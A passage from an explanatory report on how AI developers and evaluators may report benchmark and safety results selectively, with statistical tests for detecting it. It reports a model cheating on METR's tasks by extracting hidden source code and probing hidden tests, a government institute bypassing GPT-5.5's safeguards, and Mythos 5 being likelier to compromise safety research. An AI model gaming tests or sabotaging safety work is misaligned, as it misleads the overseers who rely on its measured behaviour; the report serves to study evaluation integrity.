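This is good evidence that developers curate what they show, but not that they hid bad results. The same pattern would appear if every developer chose its benchmarks before running any of them and then reported every score. Baack and colleagues studied which benchmarks appeared in the announcements, not how models scored on the benchmarks that didn't appear.

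Some of the fragmentation has ordinary causes. About 28% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so developers couldn't have used them for earlier releases. Developers also created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks, which they used on their own models. Rivals may not want to be judged on a competitor's test. But even if no rival used any of those 36, at least 110 other benchmarks were used by only one developer.

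The dataset covers only announcements. Baack and colleagues deliberately excluded system cards and technical papers, so a score missing from the dataset may be in one of those. This matters most for safety tests, because none of the 231 benchmarks addresses safety, but developers usually put safety results in system cards.

### Benchmarks that developers retire

A developer can have good reasons to stop reporting a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting a benchmark it had helped create. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limitations of the models caused the remaining failures.

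OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set of 500. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If no model could solve any of the faulty problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so a score of 80.9% was close to that limit.

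OpenAI also found that its own models and those from Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, sometimes word for word. This contamination raises scores, whereas the faulty tests lower them.

The audit was one-sided because the engineers reviewed only problems that o3 had trouble with. A test that accepts bad solutions would more likely be among the 362 problems they didn't review. Still, OpenAI published its reasons with examples and asked other developers to stop reporting the benchmark too. Epoch AI also rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

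OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, which would be a good reason to drop it regardless of how OpenAI's models scored.

OpenAI may have had a good reason to leave SWE-bench Verified and still have left partly because its models were falling behind. To check whether they were, someone could compare them with rivals in Epoch AI's own runs, which use 484 of the 500 problems. The comparison should use only scores from the same scaffold version, because Epoch AI substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, the month of OpenAI's announcement.

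Developers sometimes keep using a benchmark after someone finds faults in it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Baack and colleagues found that over 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements they studied came after that report. If a developer cites faults as its reason for dropping one benchmark, it is worth checking whether it still reports other faulty benchmarks on which its models do well.

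### Testing whether the omitted benchmarks went worse

An outsider with independent scores can test whether a developer's omissions favour its model. Suppose a developer reported 12 benchmarks for its previous model but only eight of them for the new one. An independent evaluator runs the new model and its main rival on all 12, with the same settings for both, and finds these leads for the new model:

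| Benchmarks | Lead over the rival, in percentage points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Eight reported | 5.1, 4.2, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4, 1.9, 1.1, −0.6 | 2.6 |
| Four omitted | 1.5, 0.2, −1.3, −2.4 | −0.5 |

The average lead across all 12 is 1.6 points, so the omissions exaggerate it by a full point. To find out whether this could be chance, rank the 12 leads from lowest to highest and add up the ranks of the omitted benchmarks. They come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 6th, which makes 13. If the omissions had nothing to do with how the model performed, any four of the 12 benchmarks were equally likely to be left out. The p-value is then

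p = (number of sets of m benchmarks whose ranks add up to W or less) / C(n, m)

where n is the number of benchmarks, m is the number omitted, W is the observed sum of ranks, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m benchmarks from n. There are 495 ways to choose four benchmarks from 12, and only seven of them give a sum of 13 or less. The p-value is 7/495, or 0.014.

The evaluator should use its own scores for the reported benchmarks as well as the omitted ones. A developer usually gets higher scores from its own model than an outsider does, so mixing the two sources would make the reported benchmarks look better even without selection. If the benchmarks differ greatly in size, it is better to divide each lead by its standard error before ranking. Random error in the leads makes the test less sensitive but doesn't create false alarms.

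The test can't reach significance with a single omission. Even if the developer dropped the worst of its 12 benchmarks, the p-value would be 1/12, or 0.083. But if it did the same in three successive releases, and the omissions were otherwise unrelated, the probability of this happening by chance would be (1/12)³, or about 1 in 1,700.

A small p-value can also have an innocent explanation. On a saturated benchmark, both models score near the maximum and the lead is close to zero, so a developer that retires such benchmarks will drop some of its smallest leads. An analyst can control for this by excluding any benchmark on which the best public score was already above, say, 95% before the release. If this removes the omitted benchmark with a lead of 0.2 points, three of the remaining 11 benchmarks are omissions and the p-value is 4/165, or 0.024, so saturation doesn't explain the pattern.

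Developers' training choices are harder to account for. A company may decide months ahead which benchmarks to report and train its model on the skills they measure. The model would then do better on those benchmarks even though nobody looked at a score before choosing them. The test can show that the model did worse on the omitted benchmarks, but not that the developer knew this when it left them out. A dated list of the benchmarks the developer planned to report would help settle whether it knew.

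Omissions can also be linked. If a developer replaces two old programming benchmarks with a new one, it has made one decision, so the test should keep or drop the two old benchmarks together. Otherwise, one weak area will count as two pieces of evidence.

A large p-value doesn't rule out selective reporting either. A developer might retire three benchmarks for good reasons, on which its leads ranked 6th, 8th and 10th, and withhold a fourth because its result was the worst of all, ranked 1st. The ranks add up to 25, close to the average of 26 expected by chance, so the test wouldn't detect the withheld result.

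### Details missing from published results

A developer can also publish a result but leave out something that would put it in a worse light, such as the cost of running the model, the number of attempts or the standard error. The simplest statistical check is whether the presence of this secondary measure depends on the main result. Sort the published results into a two-by-two table:

| | Secondary measure given | Secondary measure missing |
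|---|---|---|
| Main result favourable | a | b |
| Main result unfavourable | c | d |

With N results in total, the test statistic is

χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

A chi-squared statistic with one degree of freedom is significant at the 5% level if it is above 3.84. Suppose developers give the cost for 20 of the 40 results in which their model beats a rival, but for only two of the 20 in which it doesn't. The statistic is then 9.2, and the p-value is 0.002.

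Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, ran this check on scientific papers that compare AI with older methods of analysis. The papers gave numbers for performance in 86.6% of 2,507 comparisons, but for computing cost in only 45.3%. To see whether authors had reported costs selectively, the researchers tested whether papers gave a numerical cost more often when AI had performed better, using the 1,122 comparisons in which AI replaced an older method. They found no sign of this (test statistic 0.055, p = 0.81).

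In a sample of this size, a statistic of 0.055 means the two groups' reporting rates differed by only about one percentage point. Sampling error could account for about six points in either direction, so the result rules out a strong dependence but not a modest one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the comparisons in the full dataset come from only 268 papers and authors are likely to report costs the same way throughout a paper.

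An author who leaves out a cost is more likely to be embarrassed by the cost than by the performance, and the test doesn't check for this directly. The study does contain some indirect evidence. Authors gave numerical costs in 137 of 297 comparisons (46%) between AI and the simulations it replaces, where AI is usually cheaper, but in only 298 of 825 comparisons (36%) with traditional statistics, where AI is usually more expensive. Selective reporting would produce a gap in this direction, but so would simulation users being in the habit of recording how long their simulations take.

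Papers that didn't mention cost couldn't enter the dataset, so the check would miss authors who left the subject out entirely. Manso and colleagues say the check doesn't rule out every kind of reporting bias. It also covers scientific papers, not AI developers' announcements.

So much information about AI evaluations is missing that there may be little data for the check. Reuel and colleagues looked at 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, and 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the evaluation. The maximum length of the model's output was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agentic benchmarks, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were always missing. Some of these details may be in the original documents but not in the database.

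Without the evaluation settings, an outsider can't tell which of many possible scores the developer published. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported results, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside parties. But an omission this common is almost no evidence of any particular developer's motives. If developers leave out the settings for good and bad results alike, the missing settings can't show which results they wanted to protect.

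## Selective reporting in safety evaluations

A company that announces a benchmark score nearly always wants a high one, but in a safety evaluation the favourable direction depends on the test. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities supports releasing the model. So does a high score on a test of how often the model refuses harmful requests, provided it doesn't also refuse harmless ones.

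A developer can also gain from an alarming result. Security companies will pay for a model that finds software flaws, and a warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. When results are pooled, selective reporting by developers with opposite aims can cancel out. If some developers push results below a threshold and as many push theirs above it, the counts on the two sides stay equal.

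Outsiders also have to interpret independent runs of dangerous-capability tests differently. Faults in an outsider's set-up usually lower the score, so an independent run can seem to confirm a developer's score that is too low. A score clearly higher than the developer's is therefore much more informative than a matching one.

### Weak elicitation

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it suitable tools, good instructions and several attempts. A developer that wants a low score can put little effort into elicitation instead of hiding a high score. Anyone who repeats the test with the same settings will get the same low score.

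Weak elicitation can change a result far more than picking among runs does. On the 200-question benchmark used earlier, publishing the lowest of eight runs would lower the score by about 3.3 points. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the model before it. The evaluation organisation METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, though Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the result on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's low score therefore hadn't ruled out that the model was dangerous, though the higher score doesn't show that it was.

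The number of attempts matters as much as the tools. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its AI research evaluation, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts per task and published the result, about 0.72, even though the higher score was less reassuring.

Good elicitation takes time and skilled staff, so a weak set-up may only reflect a deadline. It becomes selective reporting when the effort depends on the result, as when engineers keep improving the set-up while the model scores a worrying zero on easy tasks, but stop as soon as the score looks plausible and safe. Outsiders can't see when the engineers stopped, but they can compare the settings for a model's safety tests with those for its advertised benchmarks if the developer publishes both. A developer that allows many attempts on a coding benchmark but only one on a hacking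 test should be able to explain why.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even careful evaluators can get very different numbers from the same runs. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and tried to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its interim submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR published an estimate for each way of treating these attempts:

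| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment is defensible. Counting cheating attempts as failures reflects that the model did not solve the task, although it might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids that problem but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes at least credits the model with finding the exploit.

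The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, the difference amounts to about 18 months of progress. A developer that could choose the rule after seeing the results could use the same runs to present the model as ordinary or as far ahead of its time.

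METR avoided this choice by having a standard rule and publishing the other two figures. It also said that none of the three was a robust measurement. METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That is sensible when a measurement fails, but because the conclusion depends partly on an expected value, it isn't independent evidence that the model was on trend.

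OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

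### Scaffolds, answer formats and marking rules

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measures how much the set-up affects safety scores. Gringras registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. He tested six models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model works in steps and can call simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model, and combines the answers.

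Gringras planned to collect 62,808 responses by asking six models 2,617 questions in each of four set-ups. Gringras excluded 2,696 responses, mostly because a provider had served the wrong Gemini model, and analysed the remaining 60,112. A further experiment with 4,400 evaluations compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions.

| Change in the evaluation | Change in measured safety, in percentage points |
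|---|---|
| ReAct instead of direct answers | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent instead of direct answers | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce instead of direct answers | −7.3 |
| Open-ended instead of multiple choice, social bias | +4.8 |
| Open-ended instead of multiple choice, sycophancy | +19.6 |

The averages hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The sycophancy ranking also changed with question format, with GPT-5.2 scoring best on multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 on open-ended ones.

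Much of the map-reduce effect may itself be a format effect, because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question, leaving the separate calls to answer an open-ended one. Part of the gaps between formats may also come from the marking rather than from safer behavior, since software extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras found that replacing the model judge with a simple keyword check for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

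The study also shows that registration doesn't prevent a researcher from changing the plan, but it lets readers judge the changes because the original plan is public. Gringras realised that the questions he had registered as a sycophancy test didn't measure sycophancy, so he added a new set in an addendum. He also replaced the registered statistical model and added a sixth AI model. He designed the format experiment after the main results had suggested it, although he froze the design before running it. He still worries that Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, was also the main model he used to build the test software. The map-reduce finding remained when he excluded Opus 4.6.

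Gringras read individual responses alongside their scores and found a scoring bug that had produced a false 48-point gap on a test of factual recall. Such checks introduce bias if a developer makes them only when a score looks bad.

Changing only the format of the sycophancy evaluation moved the average score by about 20 points, which is six times the gain from picking the best of eight runs on a 200-question test.

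### What the system cards report

System cards should let readers check such choices. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. McCaslin also led the work on STREAM, which came out after the three cards. At least two analysts normally scored each test independently, and the companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final.

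Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, at least one card fully met eight and partly met another eight. None of the cards met the other seven. For individual tests the results were poorer:

| System card | Criteria at least partly met, best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues chose these cards because they were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' cards would probably have done worse. Missing details don't show that a company reported its results selectively, but two of the gaps matter for detecting whether it did. No card fully described how the company had elicited the model's capabilities, and none gave concrete conditions under which the company would have reached a different conclusion about the risk.

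The version of a test can hide an increase in capability. OpenAI's system card gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of practical virology knowledge in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think the easier version may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-answer version, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the version to hide the gain.

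The lack of stated conditions for crossing a risk threshold is the more serious problem, because a reader could know every score and still not know whether a model is below the threshold. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have put them in its High category. On three of its four biology tests, o3 had matched or substantially beaten human experts, and the remaining test was close to saturated. OpenAI didn't say what results would have put the model in the High category. DeepMind gave six multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

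When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that one set of biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic reported that the new models were below the threshold on those tests but didn't repeat the warning.

The companies' conclusions may still have been right. A model can outscore experts on written questions without being much help to a novice in a laboratory, and a company may have evidence that would be unsafe to publish. But if a company doesn't say in advance what score would change its conclusion, it can choose the threshold after seeing the score, and readers couldn't tell from the scores that it had done so.

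Simula's more recent *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card included this result, but Simula's researchers say it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

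Anthropic published the unfavourable result, so this case is closer to OpenAI's announcement of the higher of its two FrontierMath figures for o3 than to omission. Readers who stop at the headline are misled in much the same way. Simula also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and comparisons with competitors' models, though Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contaminated training data.

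### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, to learn what it is capable of, or afterwards, to learn what a user could get out of it. A developer that publishes only one of these results can choose which one readers see. Suppose a model knows the answers to 75% of a set of dangerous questions and refuses to answer 60% of them, regardless of whether it knows the answer. If the test counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 30%. A reader might conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, although anyone who bypassed the safeguards could get correct answers to 75% of the questions.

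Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most companies did not report safety results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but published no results with safeguards, while Google published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta said it had tested Llama 3.1 and detected no meaningful help to malicious actors, but did not publish the results. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

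The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and company practice may have changed since. The pattern also doesn't show that any company chose the more flattering kind of result, because outsiders don't have both kinds for most of the models. A company that always reports the same kind, regardless of the scores, isn't reporting selectively.

Bowen and colleagues' own tests show how much leaving out half of the results can mislead readers. On questions about chemistry relevant to weapons, GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores would think the models equally risky. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so as a substitute, their first test used questions mild enough not to trigger refusals.

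Safeguards also keep changing, which makes them harder to check independently. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way to bypass the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, so readers have only OpenAI's account that the fix worked.

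Later outside tests can't fully settle whether a company reported its safety results selectively. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now on sale is the one that was tested. A company can change a filter or a hidden instruction without changing the model's name. If an outsider finds more harmful answers than the system card reports, the company may have reported its results selectively, or it may have changed the system since.

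### Changing the threshold

Developers can also make a result fit a threshold by changing the threshold, which is set in their safety frameworks. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 public versions of these frameworks from twelve developers. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and recorded whether each was strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or newly added. He counted a change as material if, for instance, it affected who or what the commitment covered, how binding it was, or where a threshold was set.

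He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of each change. Eight of the pairs had such an account, with 392 material changes between them:

| What a reader of the developer's account would learn | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that something changed in this kind of commitment | 134 | 34% |
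| Nothing about it | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure, that 64% of changes were "silent", combines the last two rows and reflects his stricter definition of silence. The 30% figure is safer to quote for changes that developers didn't mention at all. In both cases the new text was public, so a reader could have found the change by comparing the two versions line by line.

Across all twelve pairs, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers failed to announce 70% of the weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Changes within one revision are not independent, so the p-value of 0.022 for this difference is too small. As a rougher check, weakenings were less often announced clearly than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If either direction were equally likely, this would happen in at least seven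 of eight revisions about 3.5% of the time.

The main weakness is the coding of the changes. Language models from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first pass, and Zhu is the only person who has coded them. Two other Claude models agreed closely with him on whether commitments had become weaker, but less closely on whether developers had announced the changes. In a sample of fifty, they disagreed mostly about whether a vague announcement was enough to count. These disagreements affect the 64% figure more than the 30% figure.

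Only 69 of the material changes concerned thresholds or the events that trigger an evaluation, and several of these removed a number. DeepMind had a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research "substantially", with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example. The revised version refers only to "historical rates", though DeepMind said in its announcement that it had sharpened its capability levels. Numbers make a threshold easier to check. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported on a heavily redacted METR study which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Such an estimate is much easier to compare with a threshold of twice the earlier rate than with one of "substantial" acceleration.

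Zhu doesn't infer any motive, and his counts don't show that developers moved thresholds to accommodate their results. Showing that would require comparing the changes with evaluation results. Suppose a developer has ten thresholds and its latest model has come close to three of them. If the developer then weakened three thresholds chosen at random, the probability that they would be the same three is 1 in 120. There might still be a good reason for weakening those three, because developers learn most about a badly written threshold when a model approaches it.

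### Whether results bunch below risk thresholds

If developers steer results below risk thresholds, there should be too many results just below the thresholds and too few just above. A caliper test, which compares the counts in narrow bands on either side of a threshold, could detect this given enough results.

The number of results needed to detect selective reporting depends on how many results developers move across the line. If they move half of the results that would have landed just above the line to just below it, 75% of the results near the line will be below it, instead of 50%. A one-sided binomial test at the 5% level needs 23 results near the line for an 80% chance of detecting this.

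But most results are not near the line. With bands a quarter of a standard error wide, at most 20% of honest results fall within them, and only if every model's true score is exactly at its threshold. If standardised results are instead spread around the thresholds with a standard deviation of 3, about 7% do. The total number of threshold decisions needed is therefore much larger:

| Share of results just above the line that end up just below it | Nearby results needed | Decisions needed, true scores all at the threshold | Decisions needed, results spread out |
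|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| Half | 23 | 120 | 350 |
| One fifth | 155 | 790 | 2,300 |

The public record is much smaller than this. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the safety evaluations of eight companies' leading models. Its comparison lists about a dozen decisions or tests against named risk thresholds, all from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other five companies disclosed no classification under a safety framework. At that rate, collecting 350 decisions would take almost thirty rounds of leading models. A company's decisions about successive models are also not independent, because the same staff often use the same tests.

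Most of these decisions don't come with a number to put in a band. A company usually considers several tests together with expert opinion, and its classification may be precautionary. OpenAI, for example, said it was treating GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. METR set aside the one relevant measurement it had made when it reached its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol and AI self-improvement. Such a judgement can be biased towards the convenient side of a threshold, but it has no standard error, so its distance from the threshold can't be standardised.

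More of the evidence may come to depend on judgement. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, in one of METR's new tests, models design evaluations and its researchers rate them. The researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful.

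An outsider could try to get more data from the lower-level cut-offs that some companies set for individual tests, but many of these tests are too small. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. For a model that answers 70% correctly, the standard error is about 8 points, so a band a quarter of a standard error wide covers 2 points. Possible scores on 33 questions are 3 points apart, so each band contains either one possible score or none.

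Even a clear excess of results just below a threshold could have an innocent explanation. A developer might release a model early because further training would take it over the threshold before the required safeguards were ready. The model would then really be just below the threshold, and the framework would have worked as intended.

### Models that developers declared over the line

Some developers have announced that their models crossed safety thresholds, which is evidence that they don't always arrange to stay below them. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind reported earlier that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the early-warning alert level for one of its cyber thresholds but had not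 reached any of the thresholds themselves.

These declarations can disadvantage the developer, because a higher classification can require stronger safeguards or restrict who may use the model. They can also attract customers, especially in cybersecurity, where the dangerous capability is close to the one customers want. The finding about chemical and biological weapons is probably better evidence of candour, since few legitimate customers would choose a model for that ability.

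Outside confirmation is limited. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, but it studied the model's effect on AI research and didn't set out to check Anthropic's compliance with any threshold. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, which METR then approved.

Outsiders can learn little from the declarations about borderline cases. A developer might rerun a test or soften a judgement only when a model is slightly over a threshold. Such a developer would still declare a model that was far over, because no reasonable choice of settings would bring the result below the threshold. To find out how developers treat borderline cases, an outsider would need the first result of each evaluation as well as the published one.

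## Incentives to select and reporting rules that expose it

Knowing what a developer stands to gain helps an outsider decide which expected value to test against, and whether to look for scores that are too high, too low or too close to that value. This knowledge alone doesn't show that the developer selected its results.

### What each incentive rewards

| Source of pressure | Expected value | Selection it favours |
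|---|---|---|
| Customers and investors compare models by their scores | A rival's score, or simply the highest possible | Publishing the best of several runs, variants or settings, and leaving out weak benchmarks |
| The developer has already published a forecast or claim | That number | Publishing the nearest result, and checking surprising results harder than welcome ones |
| A release rule attaches costs to a dangerous capability | The risk threshold | Weak elicitation, or publishing the lowest result |
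| Managers set a target for staff | The internal target | Ending the search for errors once the score reaches the target |
| An outside evaluator needs the developer's access or contracts | The developer's own score | Softening or withholding a result that disagrees |

These pressures can conflict. A developer that wants a high coding score in its announcement and a low score on a hacking test can get both by using generous settings for the coding test and sparse ones for the hacking test.

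Against these gains, a developer has to weigh the cost of being caught. Suppose a flattering result is worth B to it, exposure would cost C, and the chance of exposure is p. Selection then pays if

B > pC

For Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond, a paired rerun would have detected that the reported score was the best of eight runs about one time in six. If that were the only risk, the penalty for exposure would have to be more than six times the benefit of the result to deter a developer. Most results carry a much smaller risk of detection because hardly any have a second source. The risk is larger for headline claims about famous models, since thousands of users try the model within days and rivals have a reason to check. Even then, a developer can often attribute a gap in scores to different settings, which reduces C, and the explanation may well be true.

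Users and rivals mostly punish developers for reporting scores that are too high. They have no reason to complain about a score that matches the forecast, and customers don't feel cheated if a model is better at hacking than its system card suggested. Fear of exposure therefore does less to deter developers from selecting results that match a forecast or fall below a risk threshold than from selecting inflated ones.

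### Who paid for the study

The best evidence that such incentives affect results comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled comparisons of manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, 64% of the manufacturers' studies would report favourable efficacy results and 67% would reach favourable conclusions.

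The cause is less clear. Standard quality checks didn't explain the difference, since the manufacturers' studies were about as well randomised as the others and more often well blinded. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success. Within Cochrane, Lisa Bero argued that reviewers should count funding as a separate source of bias, because the usual checks don't cover problems such as the choice of comparison drug. Jonathan Sterne replied that reviewers should look for the specific faults that funding might cause.

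A review by Heres and colleagues (2006) of trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other found that about 90% of the company-sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine beat risperidone in some trials and lost to it in others, depending on who had paid, so sponsors backing likely winners can't be the whole explanation. Either selective publication or a convenient choice of doses and patients could produce this pattern. An AI developer that runs its rivals' models for its own announcement has similar choices to make.

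OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath raised the same worry about a benchmark. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it, and disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced o3's score. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI later said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom hadn't known. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, apart from a hold-out set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

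None of this shows that OpenAI selected or inflated its result, and Epoch AI published a much lower score for the released model despite the funding. But a company that holds the questions can run the test as often as it likes without any outsider counting the attempts. A hold-out set gives some protection against training on the questions, but not much if it is small. If a model solves a quarter of 50 hold-out problems, its score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

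### Evaluators who expect failure

Some evaluators instead expect AI to do poorly. A critic who has said that AI can't do a job, or a professional whose own job is at stake, may prefer that it fail. They can easily get that result by testing an old model and presenting its failure as a finding about AI in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, looked for signs of this in academic papers. They identified 18,574 papers that test language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. For 12,668 of these, they could calculate how far the best model tested lagged behind the best one available at the time of testing. They measured this gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

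The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure depends heavily on the assumed testing date. Most papers don't give one, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming 365 days reduces the median to 3.83 points, and among the 746 papers with a usable stated date, it was 3.52.

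Papers with negative conclusions did not have the larger gaps that would be expected if authors had picked old models in order to report failure. After adjusting for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers than in positive ones, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. The upper end of that interval is only about 2% of the median gap.

This is evidence against widespread selection of old models by sceptics, but it isn't very strong. A language model labelled the conclusions as positive or negative, and its agreement with human coders fell slightly below the study's preset standard. The analysis also left out the authors' affiliations, which Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to include as a rough measure of access to better models. The absence of any link is a little odd, because weaker models fail more often, so negative papers should have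 somewhat larger gaps even if every author were impartial. Perhaps researchers give older models easier tasks, or perhaps the labels are too noisy to show the link.

The test also can't detect an author who tried a new model and an old one and published only the old one's failure, because it compares papers with each other. Gringras and Salahshoor make no claim about motive. Cost, access and slow publication could all explain why academics test old models. Readers can be misled even without selection, because about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model studied.

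### Preregistration and registered reports

A researcher who preregisters a study files a dated plan before collecting the data. For an AI evaluation, the plan would name the model version, the questions, the settings, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and how crashed runs will be handled. It would also state the expected value and, for a safety test, the score that would change the developer's decision. A reader can then see whether the developer changed any of these after the result came in.

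In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result, so neither the author nor the editor can drop it because the result is disappointing. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison of psychology papers by Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of 152 standard papers and 44% of 71 registered reports had positive results.

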